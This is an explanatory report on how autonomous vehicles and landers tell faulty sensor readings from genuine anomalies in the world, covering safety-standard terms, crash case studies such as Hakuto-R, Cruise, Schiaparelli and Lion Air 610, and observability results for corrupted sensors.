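# How robots and autonomous vehicles tell faulty perception from real anomalies in the world

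## What is the difference between a faulty sensor and a surprising world?

Robots and autonomous vehicles sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and track their own motion with other sensors. Sometimes a reading does not match what the machine's software predicted. Either the reading is wrong or something unexpected is out there, and the machine has to act on one explanation or the other. Attribution means judging which of the two produced the reading.

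Suppose a car is driving on an open road, guided by a single forward camera, when a dark shape suddenly appears in the middle of the image. The shape may be mud on the lens or a tyre lying in the lane. At 100 km/h, the car would reach a tyre 50 metres ahead in less than two seconds, so it should already be braking. If the shape is mud, braking hard achieves nothing and risks a rear-end collision.

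### What goes into a reading

A short equation sets out where a sensor reading comes from:

*y* = *h*(*x*, *e*) + *n* + *f*

The reading *y* could be a grid of brightness values from a camera or a single distance from a range finder. The state *x* covers both the machine and the world, including the car's position and speed, the road, the other traffic, and the tyre if there is one. The viewing conditions *e* include light, fog, rain and dirt on the glass. The function *h* gives the output that a healthy sensor would produce for that state under those conditions. The noise *n* is the small random scatter that every healthy sensor has. The fault term *f* is zero as long as the sensor, its calibration and its software are in order.

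A laser range finder 20 metres from a wall might report 20.02 metres and then 19.99, which is noise. If a knock upsets its calibration and it starts to report 20.5 metres, *f* is about half a metre. In thick fog it might report 6 metres because the pulse bounced off droplets. The instrument timed a real echo correctly, so *f* is still zero and the change is in *e*.

The added term *f* can represent faults that change over time, not only constant offsets. If a camera freezes and keeps repeating an old frame, *f* is the difference between that frame and the one a working camera would deliver, and this difference changes as the car moves.

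The machine receives only *y*. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), likewise states that a complete and true scene exists only in simulation, and that a vehicle or human driver perceives an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth".

### Four causes of a surprise

A reading is surprising only relative to an expectation. The software keeps running estimates of the state, *x̂*, and the viewing conditions, *ê*, and uses an approximate model, *ĥ*, to predict the next reading from them. The residual is the difference between a sensor's reading and the value predicted by a model or another sensor. Here it is *r* = *y* − *ĥ*(*x̂*, *ê*), where *y* is the reading. If the model predicts 60 metres of clear road and the range finder measures 25, the residual is −35 metres.

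Putting the measurement equation into the residual, and adding and subtracting two middle terms, splits it into pieces:

*r* = [*h*(*x*, *e*) − *h*(*x̂*, *e*)] + [*h*(*x̂*, *e*) − *h*(*x̂*, *ê*)] + [*h*(*x̂*, *ê*) − *ĥ*(*x̂*, *ê*)] + *n* + *f*

The bracket that swaps *x* for *x̂* is large when the world differs from the estimate, the one that swaps *e* for *ê* is large when the view is worse than assumed, and the one that swaps *h* for *ĥ* is large when the model itself is inaccurate. The order of the swaps slightly affects the size of each bracket but not their total. Together with the fault term, these brackets give four possible causes of a large residual besides noise, and any of them could have produced the dark shape.

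Suppose a block of pixels on the image chip of a car's camera has died. This is a sensor fault, meaning a defect in the sensor, its calibration or its software that makes its output wrong. The dead patch will appear in every frame wherever the car goes. The car should stop relying on that part of the image, use whatever other sensors it has, and get to a workshop, because washing the lens won't fix the chip.

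A camera with mud on its lens differs from a faulty one because it still works as built. Mud, like fog, glare, dust and darkness, is a degraded viewing condition that spoils the data from a working sensor. A washer jet removes the mud, and in fog or low sun the car can slow to suit the shorter view until the view clears. The camera then works as well as before, so treating it as broken would mean losing a useful sensor.

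The tyre is a genuine anomaly, a rare or unexpected event or state of the world that the sensor reports correctly. ISO 21448 lists a similar case, a tree falling on to the street 50 metres ahead, as an example of an event. The car should act on the reading by braking or steering. Any part of the software that smooths away odd readings does harm here.

The shape might also be a patch of fresh tar. Any driver would cross it without hesitating, but if the camera software learned from images that contained no such patches, it may well label this one an obstacle. Nothing is wrong with the camera, its view or the road. The car should drive on, perhaps a little slower, and the lasting fix is to add images of such patches to the training data. Researchers use the term "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty that more data would reduce. Many learned systems turn pixels into a list of objects rather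 than predicting sensor readings, so the gap in training shows up as a wrong or unstable label instead of a large residual.

These causes overlap in practice. A tyre in the lane is rare and probably rare in the training images too, so the software may handle it badly even though the camera captured it clearly. Two causes can also occur together, as when mud on the lens hides dead pixels in the sensor.

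Robotics researchers have not always distinguished between the causes of anomalies. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, found that the word "anomalous" was used in at least three senses. A data point can be extreme (beyond some threshold), isolated (far from nearly all other points) or abnormal (inconsistent with a trusted model). In their example, an auditor examines a very large company whose income and taxes are both extreme, but the ratio between them is ordinary, so nothing is abnormal. A residual measures abnormality, so it is only as good as the model that the engineer trusts. Gupta and colleagues also describe a robot built for flat ground that is on a slope. The slope breaks one of the assumptions behind the robot's model of normal behaviour, and monitoring systems at the time did not check such assumptions.

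Gupta and colleagues also describe a disagreement over whether data can be wrong at all. One school of thought holds that only the interpretation of data can be anomalous. A person who sees a UFO did receive that light, but misinterpreted it. The other view, which they call arguably more practical, allows engineers to declare data flawed. When a passing car splashes water over a lidar, the sensor's view is compromised for a few seconds and the machine should ignore its readings. The measurement equation suggests a limit to the first view. It can account for the splash, since the laser pulses really did bounce off water, but not for a dead pixel, which reads dark even when light reaches it.

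### Fault, error and failure

The car industry has a settled vocabulary for defects. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's safety-related electrical and electronic systems. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) restate its three basic definitions in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when a fault manifests and ends an intended behaviour.

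In the car with the dark shape, the fault might be a cracked solder joint behind the image chip. On a bumpy road the joint opens, and a block of pixels reads black where the road is grey. That incorrect reading is an error. If the camera can then no longer provide a usable picture of the lane, that is a failure. A crack that never opens is still a fault, even though it produces no error.

FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving that follows ISO 26262, notes that a subsystem in an error state can be a fault in the larger system. The camera's failure is therefore a fault in the driving system. The same entry covers permanent, intermittent and transient faults. Intermittent faults come and go, for instance when a component is about to break down. They are hard to tell from real events, because a dark shape that vanishes after half a second could be caused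 by a loose joint or a bird.

"Anomaly" had a much wider meaning in this tradition than "genuine anomaly" has in this report. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 defined it as any condition that deviates from expectations based on specifications, standards or experience. That definition covers both the cracked joint and the tyre.

### Why fog is not a fault

Fog fits none of these definitions well. ISO 26262 covers deviations from a system's intended function, on the assumption that the function itself is safe. A camera that produces a grey image in fog is working as designed, but the car may still hit something. ISO wrote the companion standard, ISO 21448, for such hazards, which can arise without any of the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

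ISO 21448 describes such a hazard with two terms. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the limited range of a sensor. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the limit into hazardous behaviour. The standard's example is an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's limited ability to tell signs from vehicles, and the trigger is the circumstances that led to the mistake. Similarly, a camera's short range in fog is an insufficiency that becomes hazardous only when fog triggers it. FAME's *Operational safety* (2025) likewise lists fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among disturbances that create hazards without any system fault.

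The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better components, self-tests and spare hardware protect against a cracked joint, but they don't help a working camera see through fog. To deal with fog, designers have to add another kind of sensor or restrict the conditions in which the car may drive itself.

ISO 21448 also covers most of the other causes of surprise. These include insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, as in the tar patch case, and gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that the system was never told about. Such gaps are one way a genuine anomaly can become dangerous. The boundary between the standards is not entirely clear, though. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, and its overview lists the effects of weather and electromagnetic interference under both standards.

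Much research ignores the distinction between sensor faults and performance limits. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into five families and supply software for injecting them into recorded data. They acknowledge that ISO 21448 treats fog and glare as performance limits and triggering conditions, but they call these faults too, following what they describe as common practice in perception research. They argue that both corrupt the output and that the two often interact, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture that then condenses. This grouping is reasonable enough for building a detector of bad images, which works from the output alone. It is less helpful for choosing what the car should do next, because the right response depends on the cause, and a washer jet can't fix a cracked lens.

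### From a residual to an action

A car can't tell from a large residual alone whether a dark shape is a real object or a sensor fault. To find out, it needs redundancy, which means more than one way to learn the same quantity, from extra sensors or from a model. For example, radar gives the car a second way to detect obstacles besides the camera, and counting wheel turns gives it another way to estimate speed.

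Suppose the camera shows an obstacle at 25 metres while the radar detects nothing in the lane. The disagreement is enough for detection, which means establishing that something is wrong. Isolation means finding which component or cause is responsible. If only the camera shows the shape, and the shape stays fixed in the image while the road moves past, the camera or its lens is suspect. A majority vote among sensors can mislead, because some sensors may miss a real object. Dark rubber absorbs light, for example, so lidar may get no echo from a tyre, and a clear lidar reading is weak evidence that no tyre is there.

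Many vehicles use sensor fusion, which combines several readings into one estimate and gives less weight to those that look poor. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. A car with a faulty camera can then drive well enough that nobody learns the camera needs repair until the radar fails too.

Attribution can go wrong in two ways. False acceptance means treating a reading as true when a fault or degraded view produced it, as a car does if it brakes hard for mud. False rejection means discarding a true reading as faulty, as the car does if it dismisses the tyre as mud and drives into it. False acceptance can also happen without a surprising reading. If a camera freezes and keeps showing an empty road, the image is plausible, and a car that accepts it may hit anything that has since entered the lane.

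Reducing either false alarms or missed hazards usually increases the other. A car that needs strong evidence before it brakes will brake less often for mud on its sensor, but also for tyres in the road. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar problem for people who supervise robots. Frequent false alarms reduce their trust, but the usual remedy, raising the threshold for showing an alarm, can suppress a true alarm that occurs only once.

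A machine's policy, the rule that turns its inputs into actions, also affects where attribution can take place. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical design as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, in which the robot builds an explicit estimate of its surroundings and, ideally, each new observation is consistent with its expectations. Engineers can compute a residual at that point by subtracting the predicted reading from the real one. Newer end-to-end designs learn a direct mapping from sensor data to actions, often with a neural network that might, for example, take in a camera image and put out a steering angle and a brake pressure. They include vision-language-action (VLA) models, which map camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", to robot movements. Gammelli and colleagues hold that such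 a robot must still be able to see, think and act to some degree, but its network need not contain a predicted reading to compare with the real one. If the network brakes for mud, it has in effect accepted the reading, and no intermediate step records why.

When a trip cannot go on, an automated vehicle seeks a minimal risk condition, which FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car that cannot account for the dark shape might pull on to the shoulder and stop. The name may be changing, since GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an amendment to the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving that uses "mitigated risk condition". According to the United Nations (2026), the regulation will count as adopted six months after its notification on 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of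 the contracting parties object. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is expected to end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, in places that range from the nearest parking spot to the lane it was already driving in.

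## What has gone wrong when machines confused the two?

False rejection of a correct reading and false acceptance of a faulty one have each destroyed a spacecraft, and false acceptance has also brought down airliners. To understand such an accident, an investigator needs to know what the sensor reported, what was true, what the software concluded, and what the machine then did.

### A lander that ignored a working rangefinder

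Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lunar lander operated by the Japanese company ispace, began its final descent from about 100 km above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. A laser rangefinder measured its height above the ground, and the onboard computer also calculated its height from the acceleration and rotation sensed by an inertial measurement unit. According to SpaceNews, which covered ispace's briefing on the crash, the two figures had converged before the lander neared its landing site in Atlas Crater.

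The lander then flew over the crater's rim. The ground below it dropped by about 3 km, and the rangefinder's reading correctly rose by the same amount. The inertial unit registered no such rise, because the lander had not climbed. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software attributed the difference to an abnormal value from the sensor and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on.

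After that, the computer relied on the inertial estimate alone. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was upright, moving at less than 1 m/s, and still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly on its thrusters until the fuel ran out, then fell. SpaceNews reported an impact speed of more than 100 m/s.

In the measurement equation, the residual came from a change in the state *x*, but the software attributed it to the fault term *f*. Once the software had shut out the rangefinder, nothing could correct the inertial estimate, so the two figures could not converge again. The step at the rim accounts for only 3 km of the final 5 km gap. ispace did not explain the rest, but an uncorrected inertial estimate drifts, and the ground may have kept sloping down inside the crater.

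Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the company had deliberately chosen the filter "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". If a broken rangefinder suddenly added 3 km to the true height, a lander that relied on the reading would brake far too late. A jump of that size can't be real over flat ground, so rejecting it there is correct.

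ispace had also first planned to land on flat ground, at Lacus Somniorum, a basalt plain with few craters. It moved the landing to Atlas Crater after the February 2021 critical design review, the formal check of the finished design. The company ran many landing simulations but later found that they had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. Gupta and colleagues' robot had the same problem on a slope, because its monitoring software had no information about which terrain its definition of "normal" depended on. A filter can compare how likely a jump is under each possible cause, but it can identify the real cause only if the designers have included it among the possibilities.

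The American company Draper developed the software, but Ujiie said ispace accepted the blame because the failure stemmed from requirements ispace had set.

### A trapped pedestrian diagnosed as a broken sensor

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove on for about 6 metres with her underneath it.

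Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and the published report includes a technical reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline. The times below count from the moment the taxi hit her, and speeds are converted from miles per hour.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk beyond the junction. The taxi is doing about 9 km/h and speeding up. |
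| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and a Nissan in the next lane point to a possible collision. The taxi's software does not consider one. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her. It recognises her on and off until −0.3. |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead. Immediate braking would have avoided contact. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
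| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h. The software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins at perhaps 32 km/h. |
| 5.8 | The taxi enters a degraded mode and begins to slow down. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest. |

The first of the software's two mistakes after the impact was about the woman's position. Just before contact, the taxi's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The collision software placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it, and so classified the crash as a side impact. Clearing the lane can be sensible after a glancing blow from the side. The taxi began to pull over to reach its minimal risk condition a twentieth of a second after stopping, a decision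 to which a map error also contributed. A wide-angle camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

The car later misjudged a reading from one wheel-speed sensor, which showed about 32 km/h although the car never exceeded 12 km/h during the manoeuvre. The reading was correct, because the wheel was spinning against the trapped woman. But a diagnostic program compared the wheels, found that their speeds differed, and reported what the Quinn Emanuel report calls a "failed wheel speed sensor" (quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian*, 2024). The car then stopped looking for a place to park.

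That search could have taken the car up to 100 feet, or about 30 metres. By wrongly rejecting the wheel sensor's reading, the software probably spared the woman up to 24 metres of further dragging. This was luck, because the software's response to a broken wheel sensor was to stop, which was also what a trapped person needed. If the software had accepted the reading and blamed a slippery road, it would have been closer to the truth, but the car might have kept going. Scoring a machine's attributions by their outcomes would count this error as a success.

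The Quinn Emanuel report places the spinning wheel at the left rear, but Koopman, following Exponent, places it at the left front. The front is more plausible because Cruise used the Chevrolet Bolt, which has front-wheel drive. Koopman also lists the spin as a traction-control event and names wheel slip as the trigger for the degraded mode, without mentioning a failed sensor. Traction control exists to deal with real slip, so one part of the car may have treated the spin as real while another treated it as a bad reading.

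Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the crash, so the accident falls under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault. Koopman draws the same conclusion and adds that the car had enough evidence to remain stopped, because its software had tracked a pedestrian until a moment before the impact and then lost her.

### A Mars lander that calculated it was underground

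Schiaparelli, a test lander of the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 because its software acted on a bad reading. Its parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). Shortly afterwards, the inertial measurement unit reached the top of its measuring range. It stayed there for about a second, longer than ESA expected, according to an agency statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016).

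Engineers call this saturation. A saturated gyroscope reports its maximum value whatever the craft is doing. The software estimates the craft's orientation by adding up the rotation rate over time, so even a brief error in the rate leaves a lasting error in the angle. For instance, if the reported rate is wrong by 100 degrees per second for one second, the estimated angle is wrong by 100 degrees from then on.

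A correct reading from Schiaparelli's radar altimeter then made things worse. A radar measures the distance *d* along its beam, and the height of a craft tilted by an angle *θ* is roughly *d* cos *θ*. When the estimated tilt passed 90 degrees, the cosine became negative, so Schiaparelli's computer calculated that the craft was below the ground.

The software acted as if the lander were already on the ground, though it was still about 3.7 km up. It released the parachute early, fired the braking thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the equipment meant for the surface. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* estimates that the lander hit the ground at 540 km/h.

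It is debatable whether saturation counts as a sensor fault. A gyroscope whose reading stops at the end of its range is working as built, and ISO 21448 would call the limited range a performance insufficiency. But accepting the saturated value as a real measurement was a defect in the sensor's software, and therefore a sensor fault, because it turned a limit that engineers knew about into a wrong output.

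A falling probe can't have a negative altitude, so even a crude plausibility check could have exposed the error. BBC's *Schiaparelli* reports that the official inquiry team believed the craft could still have landed safely if other checks had been in place. ispace's filter would probably not have helped, because it compared the altimeter with the inertial estimate and treated the inertial estimate as correct. On Schiaparelli, the inertial estimate was the part that had gone wrong, so the filter might have rejected the radar, the one instrument that was right.

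The inquiry also listed insufficient computer modelling of the parachute's dynamics among the root causes. The simulations for both landers had left out something ordinary that the software later had to handle: for one, the jerking of a probe when its parachute opens, and for the other, the drop in the ground inside a crater's rim.

### One sensor with a constant error

The faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 did not give such an absurd reading. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. It had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wings stall and lose lift.

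Mechanics had replaced the left sensor the day before. Keneally (2019), in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*, reports that the installation left it with an undetected error of 21 degrees. This is the simplest kind of fault in the measurement equation, a constant *f*. The sensor's reading showed the nose far too high when it wasn't. A program called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) responded to this reading by pushing the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots pulled it back up.

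The right sensor was giving a different reading throughout. According to Arkansas Online (2019), the two sensors were 21 degrees apart shortly after take-off, so comparing them would have produced a large residual, but MCAS did not compare them. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who wrote that the designers had made MCAS rely on a single sensor, which left it vulnerable to a wrong reading from that sensor. Code7700, a website for pilots, explains that each of the aircraft's two flight control computers could have obtained the other's data, but the design did not allow it to use that data.

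When two sensors disagree, it isn't clear which one is wrong. This hardly matters for MCAS, because the aircraft can do without it in normal flight, so the disagreement alone would have been enough reason not to push the nose down. The aircraft had both sensors, but Boeing's design didn't compare them before MCAS acted.

Boeing counted on the pilots to catch a malfunction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes an assumption, taken from US guidance, that a crew would react to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and the investigators wrote that the pilots did not understand what was happening or know how to resolve it. Some information that might have helped them was missing from the maintenance log, which did not document a stall warning that had run continuously on an earlier flight.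 This omission was one of the nine contributing factors.

Less than five months later, MCAS pushed the nose down on a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019. The crash killed 157 people (Albright, 2019).

### Cameras that could not see, and warnings that came late

A sensor can also mislead a machine without being defective or giving a strange reading. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) suspects this of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver-assistance system it is investigating. FSD steers and brakes using only cameras to perceive the road, and the driver has to supervise it and step in when necessary. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

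NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains.

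In these crashes, conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust degraded the camera images. The software meant to detect such degradation either missed it or issued no alert until immediately before the crash, and FSD kept driving. Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A washed-out image can be more dangerous than a strange one. Mud on a lens at least adds a dark shape to the picture, but glare can erase a car from it, and the software may interpret what remains as an empty road. No large residual then appears unless the software still predicts the missing car or can compare the image with another sensor's data. Acting on such an image is a false acceptance, like trusting a frozen camera that keeps showing a clear lane.

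Tesla started work on an update to improve its degradation software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash of November 2023 and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. This implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it.

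In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla, among other things, why a 2024 software update had changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency also demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets this demand as directing the investigation at Tesla's decision to remove radar. That is a fair reading of the request, but the document's title is poor evidence of its contents. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and the investigation was still open in early December 2026.

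### The opposite complaint

On the day of that letter, NHTSA closed a 2022 investigation into the reverse problem, Tesla cars that slowed down unexpectedly. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency had about 300 complaints when it started, and that Tesla released software updates to address the problem in early 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA judged the hazard to be low, partly because the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

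Some of that braking may well have been false acceptance, with a car slowing for an obstacle that wasn't there. The two cases suggest that one error is more dangerous than the other. Unneeded braking mostly annoyed people, but driving on with blinded cameras may have contributed to a death.

The fall in complaints may have come with more missed hazards, since reducing false alarms can increase misses. NHTSA evidently has this in mind, as it asked Tesla in its July letter to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, along with any trade-offs Tesla observed, such as a change in the rate of missed detections. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether complaints fell because of better perception or a higher threshold.

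The closed case also does not prove that needless stopping is harmless. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal collisions in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. The cars may have stopped for something real, for something that was not there, or because of a fault, and each cause would require a different repair.

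### Why nine crashes are not a rate

One well-documented accident is enough to prove that a failure mechanism exists. ispace's flight data show that a filter against broken sensors discarded a correct reading, so such filters can do harm. Good records also show when an accident could still have been prevented. The Cruise reconstruction, which is precise to hundredths of a second, puts the last chance to avoid hitting the pedestrian at 0.78 seconds before impact.

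Such accounts come from interested parties. ispace analysed its own crash. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, which wrote the report on the Cruise crash, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. Koopman's timeline draws on that report. These interests are less of a worry for the sequence of events, which comes from recorded data, than for judgements about what a better system could have done.

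Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, called the October crash an extremely rare event and decided against grounding the fleet. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, it was the first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles of driving. If such injuries occur at random and at a constant rate, one in 5 million miles gives a 95% confidence interval from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. Vogt may have been right that the event was rare, but Cruise had driven too few miles to show it. About a month after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems.

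Tesla's crash count is also doubtful. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In a letter about Tesla's crash data, Senator Markey's office noted that a car sends no report if the crash destroys its communication equipment, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to go missing. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in the federal records in November, but redactions limit what anyone can learn about the causes. It is unknown whether poor visibility played a part.

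Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles would therefore mean little, even if the count were perfect. The crashes should be compared with the distance driven with FSD engaged in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would help but wouldn't show how many of those miles were driven in such conditions.

Cases where a machine correctly tells a fault from a real event leave even less of a record. If a rangefinder breaks and a filter like ispace's discards its output, the lander touches down safely and nobody investigates. If a car correctly ignores a smear on its lens, there is no crash to report. To learn how often machines confuse faults with real events, researchers would need a log of the surprising readings a fleet received, including those that led to no accident, and a record of what was actually there each time.

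## When can the two be told apart at all?

On Lion Air Flight 610, Boeing's software could have compared the readings from two sensors but did not. In other cases, no software can tell faulty perception from a real anomaly because the readings do not contain enough information. Engineers can often determine whether the two will be distinguishable before a machine runs, from the number of its sensors and what each one measures.

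### From one sensor to a majority

If a sensor measures *x* directly, and we ignore noise and viewing conditions, the measurement equation simplifies to *y* = *x* + *f*. Suppose the reading jumps from 20 to 30. Perhaps *x* rose by 10 and *f* is zero, *x* stayed the same and *f* is 10, or *x* rose by 4 and *f* is 6. More readings don't help, because for any history of *x*, some history of *f* would produce the same readings.

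The machine can still estimate whether a jump in its readings is more likely to be real or a fault. If real jumps of that size occur once in 10,000 readings and faults produce one once in a million, the odds are 100 to 1 that the jump is real. Those odds come entirely from what the designers knew beforehand, not from the reading itself. They hold only where the designers' figures apply, and figures for flat ground are wrong over a crater rim.

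A second sensor measuring the same quantity can help tell a fault from a real change. Subtracting *y*₂ = *x* + *f*₂ from *y*₁ = *x* + *f*₁ cancels the true value *x* and leaves *f*₁ − *f*₂. If both readings jump by 10, the difference stays at zero and the jump is real, unless both sensors failed in the same way. If only the first reading jumps, a real change alone can't explain it.

When two sensors disagree, a system can detect a fault but can't isolate it to one sensor. If one reads 30 and the other 20, the first may be reading 10 too high, or there may have been a real jump that the second missed. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a magazine for engineers, concluded that a car with two conflicting signals can trust neither and must hand control back to the driver, which is impossible in a driverless taxi.

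With a third sensor, the readings might be 30, 20 and 20. Either the first sensor is wrong, or the other two are wrong by the same amount. The readings fit both explanations equally well, so a majority vote depends on the assumption that no more than one sensor can be faulty at a time. If the designers are sure of that, the first sensor is the faulty one.

Identifying *s* faulty sensors among identical ones takes at least 2*s* + 1 sensors in total. With only 2*s*, the faulty half could all report the same wrong value and tie with the healthy half, so one more healthy sensor is needed to break the tie. Detecting that a fault exists takes only *s* + 1 sensors, because at least one is then healthy and its reading will differ from those of the faulty ones. If two sensors are faulty, for example, it takes three sensors to detect a problem and five to identify which ones are faulty.

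### Sensors that measure different things

Few machines carry five copies of a sensor. A car is more likely to have one device that measures position and another that measures speed, so a simple vote is impossible. Control theorists describe such a machine with two equations:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)

The state *x* is now a list of *n* numbers, such as position and speed. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one time step to the next, and *C* describes what each sensor measures. The errors *a* are zero for healthy sensors and can take any value for corrupted ones. Known steering or motor commands add a term that the software can subtract.

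Such a system is observable if the state can be calculated from healthy readings over a finite number of steps, which means that no two starting states produce the same readings. To test this, an engineer stacks the matrices *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix, *O*, and checks that its rank is *n*.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, proved that software can recover the state despite *s* corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed. The errors may have any size and timing, but the set of corrupted sensors must stay the same, and the healthy sensors must be free of noise. The voting rule is the special case in which every sensor measures the whole state. One remaining sensor then keeps the system observable, so 2*s* + 1 sensors are enough.

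The proof is short. Suppose two different states, *x* and *x*′, both explain the same readings, each with at most *s* corrupted sensors. Writing *E* and *E*′ for the errors over the whole period,

*O* *x* + *E* = *O* *x*′ + *E*′, and so *O*(*x* − *x*′) = *E*′ − *E*.

The right-hand side is zero except at sensors that at least one explanation treats as corrupted, and there are at most 2*s* of those. Without those sensors, the remaining ones give identical readings for *x* and *x*′, so the reduced system is not observable. If the system stays observable no matter which 2*s* sensors are removed, two explanations can't exist.

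Conversely, suppose that removing some set of 2*s* sensors makes the system unobservable. Then two different states, *x* and *x*′, produce the same readings on all the remaining sensors. Now suppose half of the removed sensors report what *x* would produce and the other half report what *x*′ would produce. The full set of readings then fits both state *x* with the second half corrupted and state *x*′ with the first half corrupted.

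A small example is a cart rolling along a straight track at constant speed. Its state is its position and speed, and it has two position sensors and one speed sensor.

| Second | Position sensor P (m) | Position sensor Q (m) | Speed sensor (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 2 |

The cart may have started at 0 with Q reading 10 metres too high, or at 10 with P reading 10 metres too low. The speed sensor can't show which, because the cart's speed doesn't depend on where it started. The rule predicts this failure because, for *s* = 1, removing both position sensors leaves only the speed sensor, and position can't be calculated from speed alone. Swapping the speed sensor for a third position sensor solves the problem. Any one of the three then gives the position directly and the speed from the change between readings.

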